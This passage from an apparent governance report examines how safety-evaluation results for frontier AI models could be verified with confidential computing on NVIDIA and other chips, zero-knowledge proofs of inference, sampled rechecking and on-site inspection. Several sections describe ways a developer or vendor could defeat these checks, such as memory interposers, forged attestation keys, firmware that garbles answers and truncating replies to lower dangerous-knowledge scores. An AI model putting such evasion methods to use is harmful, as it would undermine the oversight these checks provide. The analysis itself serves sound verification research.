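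NVIDIA's documents support Verma and Drean. The company's white paper describes encryption on the link to the CPU and, for Blackwell, on the links between GPUs, but not in the GPU's main memory. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA specifies that traffic to the external memory chips is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for ordinary servers, but does not specify this for the B200.

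The RTX card has separate memory chips on its circuit board, where someone could attach a probe. The B200's memory, like the H100's, is in the same sealed package as the processor. NVIDIA has not explicitly ruled out memory encryption on the B200, but a verifier should assume there is none.

This weakness would be hard to exploit, because an attacker would have to open the package and tap very fine connections without stopping the chip. The server's main memory is an easier target, because the TEE.fail interposer fits into an ordinary memory slot. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on that memory among NVIDIA's goals. TEE.fail defeated that protection two months later.

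### Why large models were a barrier on the H100

The H100's original confidential mode allowed only one GPU per CVM. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB, so its weights alone need at least 13 H100s. Those GPUs would be in 13 separate CVMs and could not exchange data directly, but a model split across GPUs has to exchange partial results between them for every token.

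NVIDIA's first remedy, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one CVM. NVIDIA made it generally available in 2025 with CUDA 12.8. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is still too little for the trillion-parameter model. Eight H200s have about 1,130 GB, which leaves only 130 GB for the model's working data.

Protected PCIe also leaves the traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The CVM controls all the GPUs and the switches that connect them, so the host's software cannot access them. Somebody who opened the server could in principle tap the connections, and might be able to alter a partial result without triggering an error. That would be difficult, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it, but a developer testing its model in its own building would have the necessary physical access.

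The machine also cannot change its encryption keys during a run in this mode. NVIDIA advises customers who need new keys to shut down the CVM and start another. An agent evaluation lasting several days might therefore need two or more attestations, and the certificate would have to show that together they covered the whole test.

Blackwell removes most of this barrier, although the software arrived later than the chips. In August 2025, the B200 was limited to one GPU per CVM. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who assigned eight GPUs to a CVM found that the links between them had disappeared, and was told that a later release would add support. By July 2026, NVIDIA supported groups of up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted links.

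Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model and some 460 GB of working data. Asad and Grunseid ran a 397-billion-parameter model on eight B200s in confidential mode. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on eight B300s. Both teams work for companies other than NVIDIA that sell confidential computing, but their tests show that models of this size can run inside one protected group of GPUs.

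If a developer stored the same model at two bytes per parameter, it would take 2,000 GB, more than eight B200s can hold. The test would then need B300s, a compressed copy of the model or a second server. With a second server, data would again have to take the slow route through the CPUs.

#### Rubin's larger group

Vera Rubin NVL72 is meant to solve this by treating a whole rack as one protected machine. NVIDIA describes a single security domain of 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them. With 288 GB on each GPU, the rack has more than 20 TB of GPU memory, so a model of several trillion parameters would fit inside the protected domain. VentureBeat reports that each GPU's links within the rack run at 3.6 TB per second, over a thousand times the limit cited earlier for protected traffic between H100 servers.

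So far this rests on NVIDIA's description. The challenges listed in an NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June still included attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one trusted system. Even if a rack produces 72 valid GPU reports, a verifier also needs proof that those GPUs belong to the same protected group and that nobody has added a switch or processor from outside that group. Independent researchers would need to examine that proof before a regulator relied on it.

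### Chips from other makers

There is less public evidence about chips from makers other than NVIDIA, and most of it comes from the makers' own announcements. The table shows what the makers had announced by the end of 2025 and what evidence is available to an evaluator.

| Chip | The maker's claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Private AI Compute isolates users' data on TPUs, even from Google | NCC Group's review of the service, but no public tool for checking a TPU's own report |
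| Amazon Trainium | In 2024 Amazon planned an encrypted route from the customer to its Trainium2 chips | An attestation of host software from Amazon's Nitro system |
| AMD Instinct | AMD's server CPUs support CVMs | The CPU's report, which does not cover the GPU |
| Microsoft Maia | The network between Maia 100 chips supports encryption | No public attestation |
| Huawei Ascend | Huawei researchers published a design, Ascend-CC, for attesting work on the chip in 2024 | The published design, but no public checking service |

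Google has the strongest case because it has built a working service on TPUs, Private AI Compute, and paid specialists to inspect it. A good review shows that the specialists examined the design at a certain time, but it does not give an evaluator a signed statement about a particular test. Outsiders still have to trust Google to keep running what the specialists examined.

Amazon's Nitro can provide a signed report about the host, which the Attestable Audits prototype used, but this report cannot show whether the Trainium chip beside the host carried out the calculation correctly. Similarly, encryption on Maia's network protects data in transit but provides no evidence about the chips at either end.

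### What frontier developers run on

Developers rarely disclose every chip they use, and they change hardware often. The statements below are from 2024 and 2025, so they are a better guide to each company's suppliers than to the hardware used for its latest model.

| Developer | What it has disclosed | Date | Confidential mode on those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google TPUs, Amazon Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs | October 2025 | On recent NVIDIA GPUs |
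| OpenAI | NVIDIA GPUs, with AMD Instinct planned for late 2026 | October 2025 | On recent NVIDIA GPUs |
| Google DeepMind | Trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs | November 2025 | No public attestation tool |
| Meta | Trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s | July 2024 | Yes |
| xAI | Trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 NVIDIA GPUs | July 2025 | On most of them |
| DeepSeek | Trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s | December 2024 | Yes, one GPU at a time |
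| Huawei | Trained Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 Ascend chips | May 2025 | No public attestation tool |

A chip with a confidential mode can attest a run only while that mode is on. Developers probably keep it off in training clusters, because it slows training and blocks direct traffic between servers. But an evaluation usually needs only one server, and setting up one eight-GPU machine with a supported CPU, firmware and driver is a small job for a company that owns thousands of GPUs.

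Some developers already run proprietary models on attestable GPUs. IT-Online reports that Google offers Gemini on customers' own premises, on Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing, so Google could not easily argue that Gemini runs only on TPUs. NVIDIA lists a similar arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, to protect proprietary weights. These products are meant to prevent theft, but they show that a developer can put a valuable model on an attestable machine outside its own data centre.

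The mix of chips is a bigger problem for proving which model customers use. If Anthropic had a model tested on an attested B200 server and then served half its users from Trainium, the users on Trainium would have to trust Anthropic that they were getting the same model.

### Moving a model to an NVIDIA server

Moving a model from TPUs or Trainium means changing the weight files, the program that runs the model, or both. The developer could do this on its own server or in a neutral cloud. For the neutral cloud, NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes how the weights can stay encrypted until the machine passes attestation.

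#### When converted weights still count

Some conversions change only how the weights are divided into files. A model prepared for TPUs may be split into thousands of files, each holding a slice of the weights, while an NVIDIA server may need the same numbers in eight larger slices. The converted files have different hashes, so a simple comparison with the published hash would fail.

The developer could avoid this by committing to the weight values instead of the files. It would put each block of weights in a standard order and format, hash each block, and publish a hash of the list of block hashes. Any correct repackaging of the weights would then produce the same published hash. If the developer has already published an ordinary file hash, a measured program inside the CVM can read the original files, check them against that hash, and write the new files. The attestation would include the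 hashes of the original files, the program and the new files.

Compression is different because it changes the model's parameters. Reducing each parameter from 16 bits to 8 halves the model's size and rounds many slightly different values to the same number. The result is a new model that may behave differently, as the compressed model's lower score in Attestable Audits shows. A certificate should therefore name the compressed version as the model tested.

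The choice of GPU can force a change in numerical precision. Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, but the H100 cannot. A model that a developer serves in a 4-bit format on B200s would therefore have to run at higher precision on an H100. The weights can keep the same values, but the arithmetic changes, and some of the model's answers may change too. Testing the model on a B200 would be simpler.

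#### Small differences and real faults

Moving a model to another kind of chip can also change some answers because of differences in rounding, even when the weights are identical. Turning on confidential mode can have a similar effect without a change of chip. Asad and Grunseid found that it blocks multicast, a feature that sends data to several GPUs at once. Software that relies on multicast then has to combine the GPUs' partial results another way, which may round them differently.

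These differences should be as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but a fault in the new program might change scores more often in one direction. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a compiler fault on TPUs had sometimes made Claude output the wrong words, although the weights were correct. If a similar fault occurred during a test of dangerous knowledge, the model would look safer than it was even though every hash matched.

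Putting the same harmless questions to the attested model and the public one, as suggested earlier for the Gemini trials, can reveal such faults if randomness is turned off. Suppose one system is right and the other wrong on 40 of 2,000 questions. If rounding were the only cause, each system should do better on about 20 of them. A split of 34 to 6 would be very unlikely by chance, and the evaluator should ask for an explanation before accepting the score. The comparison works only if the public service uses the same model and settings.

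A more sensitive check compares the probabilities that the two systems assign to each word of a fixed text. Small errors shift these probabilities before they change an answer. Many public services do not reveal the probabilities, so the developer would have to provide access.

For a model that already runs on NVIDIA GPUs, these checks might take a day or two. Rewriting a program that depends on TPU features could take weeks or longer, especially if the developer has to replace proprietary functions, as Google found in the Gemini trials. If a developer already sells an NVIDIA version, the evaluator should ask for that one, because paying customers would probably have noticed any serious faults.

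### Attesting only the host processor

If moving the model is impractical, a CVM on the host can still run the harness and send the questions to an unprotected TPU, Trainium or Ascend chip. The certificate would cover the test and the scoring but not the model's computation, as when a harness queries a developer's ordinary service. It could include the hash of the weights that the CVM sent to the chip, but it could not prove that the chip used those weights or that nobody changed the answers on the way back.

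The questions and weights would also be exposed, since the chip has to receive them in a form it can use. elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a model's weights are only as secure as the weakest chip and data centre that hold them. A developer using its own machines may not mind this exposure, but an evaluator would have good reason to refuse to send secret questions to the chip.

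Rechecking some of the answers would make the result more convincing. To lower a score from 20% to 14%, an operator would have to spoil 120 of 2,000 answers. If the evaluator chose 100 answers at random after the test, the chance of missing all the spoiled ones would be about 0.2%. A CVM holding the committed weights could then check whether the model would have given each of those 100 answers.

Rechecking a twentieth of the answers takes far less computing than repeating the test, both because the sample is small and because a model can read a finished answer much faster than it can write one. Even a slow CPU might be enough for short answers. The evaluator would have to allow for rounding differences between the chips, and a careful cheat could hide small changes within that allowance. Rechecking would also miss a fault in the program if it used the same code.

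## Expert assessments of trust in hardware vendors, and the alternatives

A verifier who accepts an attested result trusts at least two chip makers, and usually a cloud company too. Guards and seals can keep a developer away from a server's memory slots, but they don't help if the manufacturer kept a copy of the signing key or if closed-source firmware misreports what is running. Experts who have assessed the technology for AI governance disagree about how much this matters, mainly because they have different kinds of cheating in mind. Some alternatives require less trust in chip makers, but they cost more or reveal more confidential information.

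### What a verifier has to believe

| Belief | What could be false if the belief is wrong | Could an outsider find out? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip maker created the keys properly, kept no copies and certified no keys for chips that don't exist | The whole certificate, including the model, the test and the score | Not from the certificate. A list of approved chips would expose an invented chip, but not a copied key |
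| The closed hardware and firmware take honest measurements and keep the host out | The report names the approved harness while a doctored one runs | Rarely, since nobody outside can inspect a finished chip fully |
| The maker's signed reference values describe sound firmware | A doctored version passes as approved | Partly. A public log would show that a new value exists, but not what the firmware does |
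| The maker promptly revokes stolen keys | Forged certificates keep passing | Only if somebody else discovers the theft |
| No government has secretly ordered the maker to help it | Any of the above | Probably only through a leak |
| The cloud company guards the machine and doesn't attack it | The score, or the secrecy of the weights and questions | Possibly, by inspecting the machine or repeating the test elsewhere |

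The keys are the most serious of these problems. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report about any software without having the chip. Census Labs found that Intel can derive the key that certifies a processor's attestation key. NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of the keys, but nobody outside the company can check.

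Intel and AMD have more power over a certificate than NVIDIA does. The CPU's report contains the hashes of the model, test and score, so a CPU maker working with a dishonest developer could forge all of them. NVIDIA could not forge that report, but its closed firmware runs on the chip that computes the answers. Firmware that garbled answers about viruses would lower the score of a biology test, and every hash would still match. Running the same model on another company's chips might reveal the tampering.

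Inspecting the chips is impractical. According to the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and no known method can image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying a few samples to inspect them would not show that the remaining chips were identical. Inspectors could watch the manufacturing instead, but this would expose trade secrets that chip makers and their governments guard closely.

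#### NVIDIA's customers

NVIDIA seems unlikely to forge results for commercial reasons. It has some incentive to do so, because it sells GPUs to most of the developers that an evaluator would want to examine, and it might sell fewer chips if a bad test result delayed a large model. But banks, hospitals and governments rely on the same attestation system, and NVIDIA could lose their business if anyone discovered that it had forged a result for a customer.

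Commercial pressure is more likely to affect routine decisions, such as how quickly NVIDIA rejects a vulnerable firmware version, which gives evaluators one more reason to set their own, stricter policy.

A secret government order is harder to guard against because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so one government could pressure all three. Gloria Z considers collusion and secret backdoors plausible when national security or trillions of dollars are at stake, and thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty. An American state regulator might accept that risk, but a foreign government judging an American developer's model would have more reason to object.

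### Why the assessments disagree

RAND's guidance is the most relaxed. It lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves among off-the-shelf products, and repeats a claim by the digital-asset custody company Vaultody that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail and the other interposer attacks disprove this for current Intel and AMD servers, so a verifier should not rely on it when the developer owns the machine.

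In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester is much more cautious. Ansari reviewed the literature and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, choosing the lower rating where sources disagreed. Ansari gave the governance use of TEEs on AI chips the second-lowest rating, "requires R&D".

Part of the case for that rating is out of date. Ansari used older sources to claim that confidential mode could not cover several GPUs, but NVIDIA now supports groups of eight. The rating is also reserved for ideas without working prototypes, a description that does not fit PAL\*M or the Gemini trials.

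Ansari's concern about physical attacks has held up better. The proposed standard requires only that cheating cost a company more than complying, and that a state attacking its own chips leave evidence for inspectors to find. Today's servers do not meet even that standard without seals or inspectors, because an interposer leaves no trace in the certificate.

Five months later, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applied a similar scale to mechanisms for governing models in use, based on what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered. It rated attesting ordinary use of a model in a TEE as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years away, because the hardware exists and the companies mostly need to build it into their products. It again rated signed evaluation results as "requires R&D", which on this scale means five to ten years. Three of the four companies offered evaluation reports,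 but none signed the results.

These ratings are informed judgements rather than measurements. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The estimate of five to ten years looks too long for only signing a score, which laboratory prototypes already do, but is more reasonable for a system that must withstand a hostile government. Ansari found none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

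#### The Oxford report's two approaches

Harack and colleagues also assume hostile states but are more hopeful because they add inspectors and a neutral data centre, so that the chip's signature is not the only evidence. They conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

They describe two ways for a developer to keep its computations secret while being able to prove later what they were:

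- **Using the AI chips.** Confidential computing produces signed hashes of the code, inputs and outputs.
- **Using the network.** Separate devices record the traffic between machines and publish hashes of it, so the AI chips do not need to attest anything.

In both cases, the developer later sends the underlying data to a data centre that both sides have built and inspected together. Computers there check that the data matches the earlier hashes and run the verifier's secret tests, and only the results leave the building.

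The network approach largely avoids the need to trust Intel or NVIDIA. Network devices do not need the most advanced chips, so the two sides could use simpler ones that inspectors can examine, or make the chips jointly. Harack and colleagues suggest that such devices might take only several months of focused work, although they acknowledge that nobody knows how difficult or expensive the whole scheme would be at scale. If both approaches ran in parallel, a forger would have to defeat two unrelated sets of keys.

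The full scheme is more than a single safety evaluation needs. If a developer is willing to send its weights to a neutral data centre, the evaluator can run the test there. The hashes from the developer's own machines would be more useful for proving that the developer later served the same model to customers.

#### The premise that divides them

Gloria Z wrote her study during a fellowship with the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. She compared published designs from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil with what a treaty would require, and sorted the gaps by difficulty. She thinks engineers can deal with most security flaws by continuing to find and fix them. Reproducible software and open chip designs are possible but need money and commitment.

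She found no settled way to avoid depending on hardware vendors for the keys, or to prove that a data centre runs only the work it has declared. The second problem matters less for a test result, which concerns a single run, unless the developer can hide its unfavourable runs.

Experts mostly agree about what the hardware can do, so their disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might cheat. If the threat is a cloud administrator with no physical access, existing products are good enough. If the threat is a developer that owns the server, the verifier also needs guards or inspectors. If a government could compel the chip maker, the verifier needs some evidence that does not depend on that chip maker.

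### Proofs that do not depend on a chip maker

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here the statement is that a committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question. The developer's computer does a large amount of extra arithmetic to produce the proof, but the verifier can check it with far less work. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not Intel, NVIDIA or the machine's operator.

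Ansari credits South and colleagues (2024) with defining this kind of proof for evaluations. Such proofs were at first practical only for small models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from that period, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Provable inference improved sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proof hides the weights, and Anthropic used the Lean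 proof checker to verify the security of the underlying protocol.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve. By default, each FlashProve proof covers up to 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, which is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100, so 2,000 maximum-length questions would take about five hours and cost roughly $20 at $4 per GPU-hour.

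Long answers are harder to check. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a reply, but it applies a looser standard and cannot check random word choices. It also accepts replies that have been cut short, so in a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer could lower the score by cutting off answers just before the harmful part.

Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including random choices and the point where the model stops. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The largest models tested had about 32 billion parameters. The proof is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights. An evaluator who asks 2,000 questions per test would reach that number after ten tests.

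In FlashProve's design, one commitment can also support proofs for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents a version for commercial services that removes this limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or about 32 TB for a model with a trillion parameters.

#### What the proofs leave out

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary GPU rounding can vary from run to run. This slightly changes the model. Sable's version of one model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a sample of text. Converted versions of two other models still scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. An evaluator would have to decide whether that was close enough, or ask the developer to release the version covered by the proof.

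A bigger problem for secret tests is that the developer runs the proving software and therefore has to see the questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs of evaluation scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters. These proofs hide the weights, but the test material is part of the statement being proved, which is public. The parties could hide the questions from the developer by running the proving software inside a protected machine. A hardware flaw might then leak the questions, but it could not make a false result pass verification.

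FlashProve is too expensive for long agent tests for now. With its overhead, the 1,000 GPU-hour evaluation priced earlier would need 70,000 to 95,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $280,000 to $380,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. Attestation on a well-configured server adds about $130.

#### Checking a random part of the computation

Other systems save time by proving only a sample of the computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate numbers in a run, and the verifier then picks some of them at random to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that each check takes a few milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports only one test of sampled proofs on a 70-billion-parameter model.

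Like the random rechecking of answers described earlier, sampling can miss a single alteration but is good at catching repeated cheating. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reveals a few of the weights with each check, so it suits open models better than secret ones.

### Neutral hardware and evaluators on site

A neutral operator could also do the random rechecking suggested earlier for models on TPUs or Trainium. If both sides trust that operator completely, its machine does not need attestation either.

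The developer still has to send its weights elsewhere, which is usually its main objection. Once they arrive, repeating a short test in full would take little more compute than repeating a sample. Sampling saves more on long agent tests, but those are harder to repeat, because one different word early on can lead an agent to take completely different steps.

An evaluator could go to the developer instead of moving the weights. Inspectors monitored missile facilities under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and Harack and colleagues expect AI inspections to be less sensitive. Somebody walking through a data centre would see the building and its equipment but be very unlikely to learn a company's secrets. Harack and colleagues doubt that inspectors could regularly check millions of chips, but an evaluation may need only one server.

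*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as the only verification method deployable now, but an inspector watching a server cannot see which model it is running. The evaluator could bring a computer to hold the harness and hash the weights, but altered software on the developer's server could still change the answers. Inspection and attestation therefore work well together, since a person can look for an interposer and the hardware can report which software started.

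### Attestations from two vendors

Schnabl and colleagues' idea of repeating an audit on several kinds of TEE could mean running it once on an Intel server and once on an AMD server. A forger would then have to defeat both companies' systems.

The same arrangement makes leaks more likely, because each server has to hold the weights and the questions, and a thief needs to compromise only one. If each server has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, almost double the risk with a single server. The chance that both are compromised, which a forger needs, is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Harack and colleagues add that new hardware can introduce its own vulnerabilities, including some in the connections between different types of hardware.

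The two systems are also less independent than they look. Both servers would probably contain NVIDIA GPUs, because no other maker offers a comparable public way to check its AI chips. A flaw in NVIDIA's firmware could therefore affect both results in the same way. One government also has authority over all three companies.

A second signature on the same server, such as the TPM signature in *Proof of Cloud*, is safer for secrets because it does not need another copy of the weights, but it would not catch a CPU maker that had hidden a flaw in the processor.

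| Method | What the verifier has to trust | Approximate cost | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attested server | The CPU maker, NVIDIA and whoever guards the server | A few percent more GPU time | About 744 billion parameters in an evaluation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the checking program | 70 to 95 times the computing | About 400 billion parameters |
| Rerunning a sample | The neutral operator and its hardware | A fraction of the original test, plus moving the weights | No limit set by the method |
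| Evaluator on site | The evaluator, and the developer's software unless something else checks it | Travel and staff time | No limit set by the method |
| Two attested servers | NVIDIA, and at least one of the two CPU makers | About twice the computing | Limited by what fits on each server |

### What the law asks for

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, by agreement with their developers.

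*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power used in training and had no independent technical way to verify them.

Ansari estimates that companies could offer attested use of their models by 2028 or 2029, about when the Illinois audits begin, but that signed evaluation results would not arrive before 2031. An auditor might not have to wait that long, because it could run its own harness on a rented protected server before the developer builds a product.

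An auditor with full access to the developer's premises may not need a certificate. The certificate would be more useful to people who were not there, such as a regulator in another country that wanted to rely on the Illinois audit without repeating it.
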